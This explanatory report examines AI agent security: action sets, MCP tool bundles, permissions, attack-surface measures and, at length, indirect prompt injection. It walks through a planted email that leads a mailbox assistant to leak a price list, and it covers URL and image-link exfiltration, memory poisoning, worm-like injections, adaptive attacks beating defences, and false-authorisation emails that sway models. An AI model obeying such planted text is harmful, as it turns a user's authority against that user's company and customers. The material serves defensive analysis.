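The command line helped in all four comparisons, while programs that called tools from a fixed list clearly helped in only one. Adding the fixed list to the command line made no detectable difference. Mak and colleagues wrote the list of 60 tools for TheAgentCompany themselves to suit its tasks, so a carelessly chosen list is less likely to explain the weaker results there than on ServiceNow. The command line was also cheaper. With Opus 4.8, it cut the average cost per task on TheAgentCompany from $1.20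 to $0.37.

This is the best evidence that breadth itself makes agents more useful, but some of the gain may come from practice with the tool rather than the extra actions it allows. Developers train the leading models to use a command line. Programs that used the fixed list often failed for technical reasons, as on TheAgentCompany, where only 65% of those calls succeeded, compared with 92% on the command line. The gain was also much smaller on the professional tasks in APEX-Agents, where knowledge of the field probably matters more than access to another program.

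Some companies have concluded that agents work better with broad action sets. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, describes an internal agent that answers questions about company data. Its developers replaced most of its specialised tools with a single one that runs any shell command, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. This is a company's account of one agent. The title could mislead readers interested in security, because the agent ended up with fewer tools but a broader action set.

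The objection to a general-purpose tool is that a deployer can't take only the useful part. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that command-line tools grant full capability by default, while an MCP connector exposes only the operations its developer has declared. Mak and colleagues therefore recommend the command line where a company can isolate the machine that runs the code, and programs limited to a fixed list of operations where security or compliance rules require such a list. By their figures, a company that uses the fixed list loses 7 to 22 percentage points.

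### Shared protocols deliver tools in bundles

MCP makes it easier to connect an assistant to another system. The number of public tools in Stein's census grew from 4,888 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. Atlassian reports that its server had over a million monthly users less than six months after general release.

The protocol also affects how many actions come with each connection. The servers in the census average about nine tools each, and Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub server with 35. A company that runs a service has good reason to publish many tools, because it doesn't know what its customers will want. An agent can then get all of them without anyone deciding that it needs them. For example, a developer who connects the GitHub server so that an agent can read bug reports may also give the agent tools for changing them, unless somebody switches those off.

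It is hard to say how much of the growth the protocol caused, because tools for writing software with AI improved during the same months and made servers easier to produce. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Under a shared protocol, developers can still leave out some of a server's tools, and a server can refuse a call that the user's account doesn't permit. Atlassian's server, for example, applies each user's existing permissions and lets administrators control which AI products may connect.

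Relying on existing permissions is convenient, but it means that nobody deliberately chooses how much authority the agent gets. An employee's account has the access needed for every part of the job, and an agent that uses the account for one request gets all of that access. To give the agent less, someone has to work out what the request requires and create narrower credentials.

### Fine-grained permissions take time

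Each restriction on an agent takes someone's time, to set it up or to respond when the agent reaches it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time many stop paying close attention. If a task needs forty approvals and each takes ten seconds, the user spends almost seven minutes on them and can't leave the agent to work alone.

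Some users prefer not to approve each action an agent takes. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. On the public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's researchers suggest that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

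The alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can act freely but can't reach anything important. A sandbox needs no approvals, but Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because someone must configure it for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. Many users instead write blanket rules that allow any shell command or any Python script. When Anthropic introduced a mode in which another model reviews risky actions, it suspended such rules because they would have let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

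Many experienced users still seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, since they interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Software is easier to test and undo than most work, and Anthropic warns that users in other fields may behave differently. Claude Code asks about everything by default, so part of the change in these figures is people adjusting the settings to their taste.

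Agents keep broad action sets because configuring a sandbox or a narrow account takes time. Approvals also take time, but they limit an agent's autonomy rather than its action set, so that time explains only why users let agents work alone. The data on approvals is much better than the data on configuration, which comes mostly from developers' own descriptions of the work.

### Long tool lists make models choose worse

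Developers don't give every agent every tool, because a model has to pick the right one from the descriptions in its input, and it gets worse at this as the list grows. In a test for *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. With Alibaba Cloud's own tools, the descriptions no longer fit into the model's input once there were 752 of them. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports a drop of about ten percentage points between 10 and 100 tools, though the models in that test were small and inexpensive.

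The size of the effect varies a lot. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) reports only a slight downward trend as irrelevant tools are added to the list. Patel and colleagues gave 14 models 128 tool descriptions, and accuracy with JSON calls fell by 2.3% on average. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation nevertheless says that Claude is significantly worse at choosing tools once it has more than 30 to 50. Similar names are a common cause of mistakes. For example, a model may confuse notification-send-user with notification-send-channel and send a private message to a whole group.

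Long tool lists also cost money and take up space in the model's context. Anthropic describes a set of five servers with 58 tools whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. Its engineers have seen descriptions reach 134,000 tokens.

Developers usually solve this by showing the model fewer tools at a time. With Anthropic's search tool, the model starts with a short list and looks up others when it needs them. In internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from short lists whose length varied with the request, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. GitHub cut the number of default tools in its Copilot assistant from 40 to 13 and reports higher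 success rates on two coding benchmarks. However, a search that returns too few tools may miss the right one.

This is a reason to give the model a shorter list of tools, but it has little bearing on how broad the action set should be. An agent that can search a library of a thousand tools has all thousand in its action set, even if the model receives only five descriptions at a time. Shortening the list makes the agent more accurate without removing any of its actions.

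### Many deployers restrict agents tightly

The companies that Pan and colleagues studied often gave their agents less freedom than the technology allowed. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only read data and write reports, so engineers make any changes. Other teams let an agent write only inside a sandbox, where its work must pass automatic checks before it reaches the real system. Some put a layer of simplified functions between the agent and the production systems. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox. Agents that dealt with customers had especially narrow workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps.

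The survey and the census looked at different people at different times, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the census, in which developers increasingly install browsers and command lines. Stein counted installations up to February 2026, many of them probably by programmers experimenting on their own machines. The survey by Pan and colleagues closed in October 2025 and covered systems that organisations had deployed to users. It recruited respondents through the researchers' professional networks and agent-building events, and the researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Models have improved since then, and companies may now allow agents to do more.

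The teams set these limits mainly for reliability. They wanted the agent to do the same correct thing each time, and were willing to give up some capability for that. Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that they put correctness before security, and assumed that restrictions such as read-only access would also keep the system secure. But an agent with read-only access can still read confidential data, and 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieve such data.

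## The attack surface of a classifier and of an agent

To find out whether a limit such as read-only access keeps a system secure, security engineers list the points that make up its attack surface. NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, change something or take data out.

Many writers use the phrase "attack surface" more loosely. Theisen, Munaiah and Williams, in *Attack Surface Definitions*, reviewed 644 works and found that 71% of papers neither defined the phrase nor cited a definition. For agents, some authors count the tools an agent can use and others count the places where text comes in, and the two counts can rank the same pair of agents differently.

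### Measuring ordinary software

Michael Howard of Microsoft developed an early measure of attack surface to compare versions of Windows. He listed 17 features that attackers were likely to use, such as open network connections, guest accounts and files that anyone could change. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, added three more and set out a calculation in which each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total. An open socket, where a program listens for network traffic, adds 1.0. A service, a program that runs in the background, adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights.

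By this measure, Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3. Following Microsoft's security checklist, which involves turning off services and removing unnecessary accounts, lowered the score to 395.4. The score for Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, fell from 342.2 to 305.1.

Jeannette Wing later developed a more formal measure with Pratyusa Manadhata, which starts from the ways data crosses a system's boundary. Entry points are the parts of the program that receive data from outside, and exit points are the parts that send data out. Channels are the connections, such as network ports, through which an attacker can reach the system. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files, that both the attacker and the system can use. For example, an attacker might write a file that the program reads a week later.

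Each of these contributes its damage potential d divided by the effort e that an attacker needs to use it. If M is the set of entry and exit points, C the channels and I the untrusted data items, the attack surface is

( Σ d(m)/e(m) over M, Σ d(c)/e(c) over C, Σ d(i)/e(i) over I )

A part of the program that runs with administrator rights has high damage potential. A part that only logged-in users can reach takes more effort to attack, so it contributes less to the attack surface.

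Neither measure requires anyone to have found a bug. An open port counts even if the code behind it has no known flaw, since somebody may find one later.

### The filter and the assistant

The phishing filter has one entry point, the message, and one exit point, the label. Anyone who knows an employee's address can reach the entry point with almost no effort, but an attacker can only get a message misfiled there. The attacker can extract almost no information, except perhaps that the message got through, if the employee replies. If the company retrains the filter on messages that employees report, those messages are also untrusted data items.

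The assistant has more of everything. Apart from the employee's own request, its six tools give an attacker these openings:

| Tool | Untrusted content that can come in | Data that can go out | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_mail | subject lines from any sender | none | nothing |
| read_mail | the text of any message | none | nothing |
| read_file | files that outsiders supplied, such as invoices | none | nothing |
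| fetch_page | the text of any web page | the web address | nothing on the company's side |
| send_mail | none | the recipient and body | a message arrives in someone's inbox |
| delete_mail | none | none | a message disappears |

Four tools bring in untrusted content, two can send data out, and fetch_page does both. The model can leak a customer's name by using fetch_page to request a URL on the attacker's site with the name added to the end.

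The assistant's answer to the employee can also be an exit point, although it involves no tool. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assesses a similar system. In its example, a developer who runs a booking platform uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to help with customers' support emails. OpenClaw replies to the developer through Telegram, a messaging app. If a reply contains an image link with a customer's details in the address, Telegram automatically loads the image and so sends those details to the image's server.

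These lists show that the assistant exposes more than the filter, but they don't give a meaningful ratio between the two. Howard and colleagues warn against comparing Windows with Linux by total score, because the two systems have different features and face different threats. They also point out that a total can hide differences. With equal weights, a system with ten open sockets and no weak accounts gets the same score as one with no open sockets and ten weak accounts. They recommend comparing versions of the same system, one kind of feature at a time. The company might compare the assistant with and without fetch_page, which adds one entry point and one exit point.

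### Entry points that agents add

The mailbox assistant is a simple agent. Others have a memory, use tools from several suppliers or exchange messages with other agents, and an attacker can use any of these to get text into the model's input. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorted 74 papers on attacks by the route the attacker's data took. Some papers covered more than one route.

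Tool responses, such as the mailbox assistant's search results, were the most common route specific to agents, used in 24 papers. Another 20 papers used attacks through what the agent observes, such as a web page or a screen. A web page can contain text that people don't see, for instance in the description of the page that screen readers use. An agent that works from screenshots takes in whatever the screen shows, and in one attack researchers altered a patch of desktop wallpaper to hijack an agent during an unrelated task. A filter that looks for suspicious text would miss this attack because the attacker planted an image.

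Retrieved documents were the attack route in 17 papers. Many agents have a program that searches a document collection for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who gets a document into that collection doesn't need the model to choose to open it.

Tool descriptions can enter the model's input before the model calls a tool. The owner of an MCP server writes them, so a company that connects its assistant to someone else's server lets that owner write part of the input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious servers whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions. The assistant can read such an instruction even if it never uses the tool.

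Stored memory lets an attack outlast the conversation that started it. In Chu's example, an agent doing a routine search finds a document that corrupts its memory, and the corrupted memory affects an unrelated session weeks later. The first session contains what looks like a normal write to memory, and the later one what looks like a normal read, so an investigator would have to connect the two. The attacker may not need permission to edit the memory. In an attack called MINJA, researchers used ordinary questions to make an agent store harmful records, which it later retrieved while working for another user.

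Attacks came through messages between agents in only five papers. One of these attacks, Prompt Infection, used an instruction that copied itself from agent to agent like a computer worm. If the company's assistant accepted messages from a supplier's agent, someone who took over the supplier's agent could attack the company through it.

The most studied route was the conversation, meaning the user's query and the developer's standing instructions, which accounted for 56.8% of the attacks. Shahriar and colleagues think this is probably because researchers can conveniently test it without setting up tools or a memory. The number of papers doesn't show which routes real attackers prefer.

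Checking one route into an agent does little to protect the others. Chu offers a proof that a defence examining only one layer of an agent can't detect an attack whose payload stays in another layer. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that the defence has access to nothing else, but that assumption fits many real defences. The company's phishing filter, for example, checks incoming mail but not web pages, tool descriptions or the assistant's memory.

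### Malicious users and outsiders

A malicious user types into the agent's own interface, perhaps to get the model to break its safety rules, which is known as a jailbreak. An outsider instead changes something that the agent will read. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked commercial agents as outsiders. They built a website for an invented refrigerator, added a form for credit card details, and wrote Reddit posts that directed agents to the site. They didn't know how the agents worked inside, and they needed no knowledge of machine learning.

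The attacker of a chatbot without tools is usually the user, because nobody else writes to it, but a phishing filter has always had to process text from outsiders. Agents introduce a new risk because an outsider's text can direct actions that run on a trusted person's credentials.

Outsiders matter more for the mailbox assistant mainly because they have more to gain by tricking it. An employee who tricks it into opening a file gains little if their own account could already open it, while a stranger gains access that only the employee had. Strangers also far outnumber employees, and the company can't discipline them or close their accounts.

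When an agent has more authority than its users, a user may try to exploit that authority. For example, if a shop's customer-service agent can open every customer's record, a malicious customer can try to get other people's records just by asking for them.

Shahriar and colleagues' classification fits this distinction. They labelled an attack as a jailbreak 25 times, and 20 of those cases involved a weakness that the language model already had, though the surrounding agent sometimes made it worse. They labelled an attack as an injection 36 times, and 23 of those cases involved a weakness that exists only in agents, typically because the planted text arrived through a tool. Among the 77 papers that stated the attacker's access, 27.3% described attacks that needed no access to the model, and another 51.9% described attacks that needed only the ability to send it queries and see the results.

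Chu adds a third position, the supply-chain attacker, who tampers with a model, tool or software package before the company installs it. In one incident, an MCP server for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. An attacker who controls the code behind send_mail doesn't have to fool the model, because the code can send the attacker a copy of every legitimate message.

### Whether the action set defines the attack surface

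Stein writes that an agent's attack surface "is defined by its action space", and gives two reasons. An agent is more likely to come across planted instructions when it browses the open web or uses other general-purpose tools, and it can act on them only if it has the tools to do so. Exposure to planted text and the ability to act on it often go together, but a developer can change one without the other.

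To steal data through the assistant, an outsider needs a way to get text to it and a way to get data out. If the company removes send_mail, fetch_page and delete_mail, the three remaining tools still bring in strangers' text. That text can distort the answer the employee reads, but it can't make the assistant send or delete anything, provided the chat window doesn't load images from links. If the company instead keeps send_mail and delete_mail and removes the four tools that read, a stranger can't get text to the assistant, though it can still do damage if an employee misuses it or the model makes a mistake.

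Van hamme and colleagues build this requirement into their calculation. For a malicious customer to steal other customers' records from OpenClaw, the agent must follow the planted instructions and the data must leave the system. The analyst rates each route as low, moderate or high, and assumes that the attacker will take the easiest one at each stage. The harder of the two stages then limits the whole attack:

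likelihood = min( highest rating among ways in, highest rating among ways out )

Manadhata and Wing's measure adds up the contributions of a system's entry and exit points, so an agent with ten entry points and no exit points would still have a large attack surface.

In the OpenClaw example, cutting the command line's network connection blocked one route for sending data out, but the agent could still send email and put image links in its replies. The risk rating stayed at "very high" (9). It fell to "moderate" (3) when the analysts also limited whom the agent could email and removed suspicious links from its replies. Attackers could still send the agent malicious text under all of these restrictions, because it has to read customers' emails to do its job. The ratings come from expert judgement, not from attacks on a running system.

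Stein is therefore nearly right about effects. Planted text can't make an agent cause something it is unable to cause. The Telegram example shows only that a list of tools may leave out some of the effects the agent can cause.

Exposure is less closely tied to the agent's actions, because entry points also depend on who can write to what the agent reads. If the company blocks outside senders from a mailbox, read_mail stops bringing in strangers' text, but the assistant can still do everything it could before. Retrieved passages, tool descriptions and saved notes can also reach the model without the model choosing any action. A developer can also add an action without adding a source of untrusted text, for example a tool that books meeting rooms and returns only a fixed confirmation.

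The claim works best for browsers, which let an agent both read and act. For narrower tools, a single count can cover one of these abilities and miss the other. For example, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes hiding tools that an agent doesn't need, but it counts only the medium- and high-risk tools visible at each step. A low-risk reading tool therefore adds nothing to the count, even if planted text reaches the agent through it.

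### Why the size of the surface doesn't predict attacks

Howard and colleagues' figures show how a total can mislead. They report that Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server in 2001, didn't affect systems set up according to the security checklists. Code Red and another worm, Nimda, hit many Windows 2000 users, including one of the researchers, who didn't know the web server was running. Yet Windows 2000 as shipped scored 342.2, lower than the 395.4 for Windows NT 4.0 set up according to the checklist. Code Red depended on the web server, but the total also counted accounts, files and much else.

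Removing part of the attack surface can make a system less secure. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software. The company's phishing filter reads messages from strangers, so it is part of the attack surface, but without it more malicious messages would reach the assistant.

Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, argue that neither the number of vulnerabilities nor the attack surface fully captures how secure software is in use, partly because some vulnerabilities are never exploited. One alternative is to count only the part of the surface that has been used. *A Survey on Security Metrics* objects that attackers may use a different part in future. This is a particular problem for agents because their next call depends on what they have just read, so an assistant that has never opened a link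 from a stranger's email may do so later.

Weights are meant to correct for such differences, but someone has to choose them. Suppose the company is deciding whether to give an assistant send_mail, or fetch_page and delete_mail. One analyst scores send_mail at 8 for damage and 2 for effort, which gives 8/2 = 4. The same analyst gives fetch_page 6/4 = 1.5 and delete_mail 4/2 = 2, so the pair scores 3.5 and looks safer than send_mail. A second analyst gives the same scores, except that they rate the effort needed to exploit fetch_page at 2 instead of 4. The pair now scores 5 and looks more dangerous. Both analysts could defend their scores, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

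Even two routes of the same kind can differ greatly in how often an attack succeeds. When agents reached the fake refrigerator site through a Reddit post, they gave away private details such as card numbers in 10 out of 10 trials. When Li and colleagues gave them the link directly, the attack failed all 10 times. The agents seemed to trust the site more when they came from a well-known platform.

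The count also leaves out how easily planted text can redirect the model, so switching to a model that follows such text half as often would leave the measured surface unchanged. Manadhata and Wing designed their measure for ordinary programs, where correct code handles a hostile input safely every time. A language model may ignore an instruction in one wording and follow it in another, so the company has to attack its own assistant many times to learn how often attacks succeed.

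## How planted text becomes an action

An instruction that a stranger hides in an email becomes an action only if the model turns it into a tool call and a program runs that call. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of this attack and named it indirect prompt injection. They showed that an attacker can influence someone else's assistant by leaving text where the model will later retrieve it. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

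The researchers built a test application on GPT-4 with tools much like the mailbox assistant's. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. In one demonstration, it read an email containing planted text and forwarded that text to people in the address book, whose own assistants might then do the same. The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat with text hidden from visitors on a web page. Some prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them worked when they were placed in a page.

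These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it works. The test application returned content the researchers had prepared, and many of the results are single examples. A similar attack on a code-completion tool worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

### One message, from arrival to sent mail

Suppose a competitor of the supplier Hartmann wants to see the prices that the company pays. The competitor sends the company an email with "Hartmann delivery" in the subject line. Below some ordinary text, the message contains a request, addressed to any AI assistant that reads it, for the supplier price list. The next morning, the employee in purchasing asks the mailbox assistant whether Hartmann has confirmed Thursday's delivery. If the attack works, this is what happens:

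| Component | What it does | Does it behave as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing filter | scores the message below the threshold and delivers it | Yes. The message has no fake login page and asks no person for money. |
| search_mail | lists the message among the matches for "Hartmann delivery" | Yes |
| read_mail | returns the full text, which the program adds to the model's input | Yes |
| Language model | outputs a call to read_file for the price list | No. The developer wanted it to act only for the employee. |
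| read_file | checks the credentials and returns the file | Yes. The employee is allowed to open it. |
| Language model | outputs a call to send_mail with the competitor's address and the prices | No, for the same reason |
| Outgoing mail server | checks the credentials and sends the message | Yes |

The model is the only part of the system that does something the company didn't want, and even it doesn't malfunction in the ordinary sense. It generates a well-formed call from the text in its input, as it does on every round of the loop. Nobody has stolen a password or exploited a bug in the mail server. The company's records show an authorised account opening a permitted file and sending an email.

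### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a licence to write to any file there.

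The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing records.

The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to put output elsewhere. It also can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to files there. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new one. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

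According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Hardy preferred to solve it with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses a separate one for its statistics. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't give the compiler one. The Unix command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` works on a similar principle, because the program receives two open files instead of two file names.

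The mailbox assistant is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since it uses the employee's authority while processing a stranger's text. In Hardy's example, the compiler treated the customer's input only as a file name, but the assistant's model can treat any sentence in a message as a request. The attacker can therefore influence which tool the model calls as well as the file name it supplies.

### A wrong label and borrowed authority

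An attacker who fools the phishing filter gets only a wrong label and still needs a way to do harm, such as a fake login page. Hijacking the assistant lets the attacker use the permissions the company gave it, including access to the files and the account that sends them out.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

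In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini treats the cat that an image classifier labelled "guacamole" as a sign that attackers can also make machine-learning models fail in settings with real consequences. The mistake itself "doesn't matter", Carlini says, because nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. A failure can have real consequences when the model is an agent with access to a company's files.

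The contrast depends on what the system is authorized to do, not on the type of attack. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter's language model scores CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. This is a prompt injection, but it produces only a wrong score. Anyone who can fool a fraud classifier that can freeze bank accounts does gain some authority, but only over that one action.

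### Four premises

The argument that agents are dangerous to expose to strangers' text rests on four premises:

1. Untrusted content reaches the model.
2. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
3. The agent holds authority that the attacker lacks.
4. Nothing independent checks the action before it takes effect.

If all four are true, an attacker can sometimes cause an action they couldn't have carried out themselves. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens. If any of the four is false for a particular deployment, this kind of attack fails there.

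Most of this applies to the phishing filter too. It receives text from strangers, a sender can disguise a malicious message, and nobody reviews each label before the message moves. The difference is that the filter has much less authority than the assistant.

### Strangers' text reaches the model

Any assistant that reads email from outside senders takes in untrusted content, and attackers have started to use this. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. This finding doesn't show that any assistant obeyed the emails.

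A company could restrict the assistant to internal mail, but that wouldn't keep out everything strangers write. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who persuade users to copy text from a website and paste it into the chat. They also describe two-stage attacks, in which a short planted text contains an instruction to fetch a longer one. So if the assistant can open web pages, limiting the length of incoming messages doesn't limit the length of the attack.

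### Instructions and data share one input

David C explains the premise about instructions and data by comparing it to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website takes whatever a customer types in the search box and inserts it into an SQL command. A malicious customer can type text that the database will run as another command, such as one that deletes every order. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text only as something to search for, whatever it contains.

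Language models have no equivalent, because the employee's request and the competitor's email end up in one continuous text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. The post advises them instead to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to distrust any product that promises to stop them.

Developers use special markers to label each part of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some sources priority over others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these labels work. They put identical web text inside each kind of label and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was always the same, the probe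 could learn only the effect of the label.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, and found that the style of the text affected the probe's output much more than its label did. The probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words.

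Style also affected whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues wrote false reasoning in the target model's style to justify harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When they rephrased the same arguments in a different style, the success rate fell to 10%. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the planted text, and 70% succeeded where it measured the most. The gardening measurements come from one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models.

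Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that perfect prevention is impossible. Suppose an ideal observer sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If half of the text is trusted, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If TV were 0.98, the best possible observer would still be wrong 1% of the time.

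The formula is standard, so the conclusion depends on whether the representations overlap. For individual words they must, because "send" is the same word in a request and in an email. But a model also uses position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the representations still overlap after it does. Their result therefore supports David C's doubts less strongly than the word "impossible" suggests. It also concerns guarantees, and a model without one could still resist nearly every attack in practice.

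### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, often because they used a fixed list of known attacks. The paper instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program tries a batch of attack texts on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

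One defence marks which parts of the input to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a standard agent test, fixed attacks against these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%.

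Four of the defences were detectors, classifiers that check the main model's input or output for malicious text. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office notices, so a stricter detector would also have blocked legitimate messages. A company that adds a classifier to protect its agent therefore has to defend the classifier against adversarial examples too. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

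Unlike a stranger writing to the company, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and their attacks on detectors used the detector's confidence score as feedback. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences, sometimes with very little feedback. Together, the participants succeeded on every test in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. An attacker may also be able to practise on a copy of the same commercial product before sending anything to the company.

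### Progress through training

Nasr and colleagues do note that training produced real robustness in image recognition when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout the process, instead of collecting a fixed set beforehand. It worked only against the kinds of attack used in training.

OpenAI has since applied this idea to agents on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trains against a group of defending models. In each round, the attacker may edit one piece of untrusted content, such as the body of an email, and can test drafts on the defender. The attacker earns a reward if the defender follows the injected instructions, for example by leaking simulated private data. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has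 to find new methods, which give the defenders harder examples to learn from.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded less than 4% of the time in an exercise based on a public contest. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved". Milad Nasr is an author of both papers. The papers' findings are compatible because GPT-Red generates new attacks during training, as the earlier paper recommends.

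Other evidence also supports training against changing attacks. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, reduced the success rate of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1% on a small model that solved school mathematics problems. They also found that the same attack worked 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved content. A defence tested only in a chat window may therefore fail in an agent. However, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that leading models and defences remain vulnerable to an attacker trained against a series of increasingly robust models.

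A model that resists 96% of attacks can tell instructions from data most of the time, but not reliably. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 messages would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignores one message will probably ignore a similar one, and the company may notice the attempts. Even so, a low average success rate doesn't protect a company from an attacker who can keep trying.

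### False claims that contain no instructions

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that the usual distinction between instructions and data misses part of the problem. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the statement about approval is true, and separating instructions from data won't help it find out, because the statement isn't an instruction.

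In a test on an email assistant, ordinary attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but attacks that an automated process refined to make the action look appropriate succeeded 96.7% of the time. Another test used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with only one email in each pair claiming that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

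Part of this test measures poor judgement more than vulnerability to attack. When the user had asked only for a summary, the open model Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authorisation and 49.8% of those that made no such claim. The false claim made little difference because the model often sent unrequested replies without it. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

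*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same objection from the side of system design, pointing out that an agent may ignore every planted instruction and still put planted data into a tool's arguments. For example, a forged message might give the mailbox assistant a false delivery date. The assistant would then send the wrong date to the warehouse while doing exactly what the employee asked.

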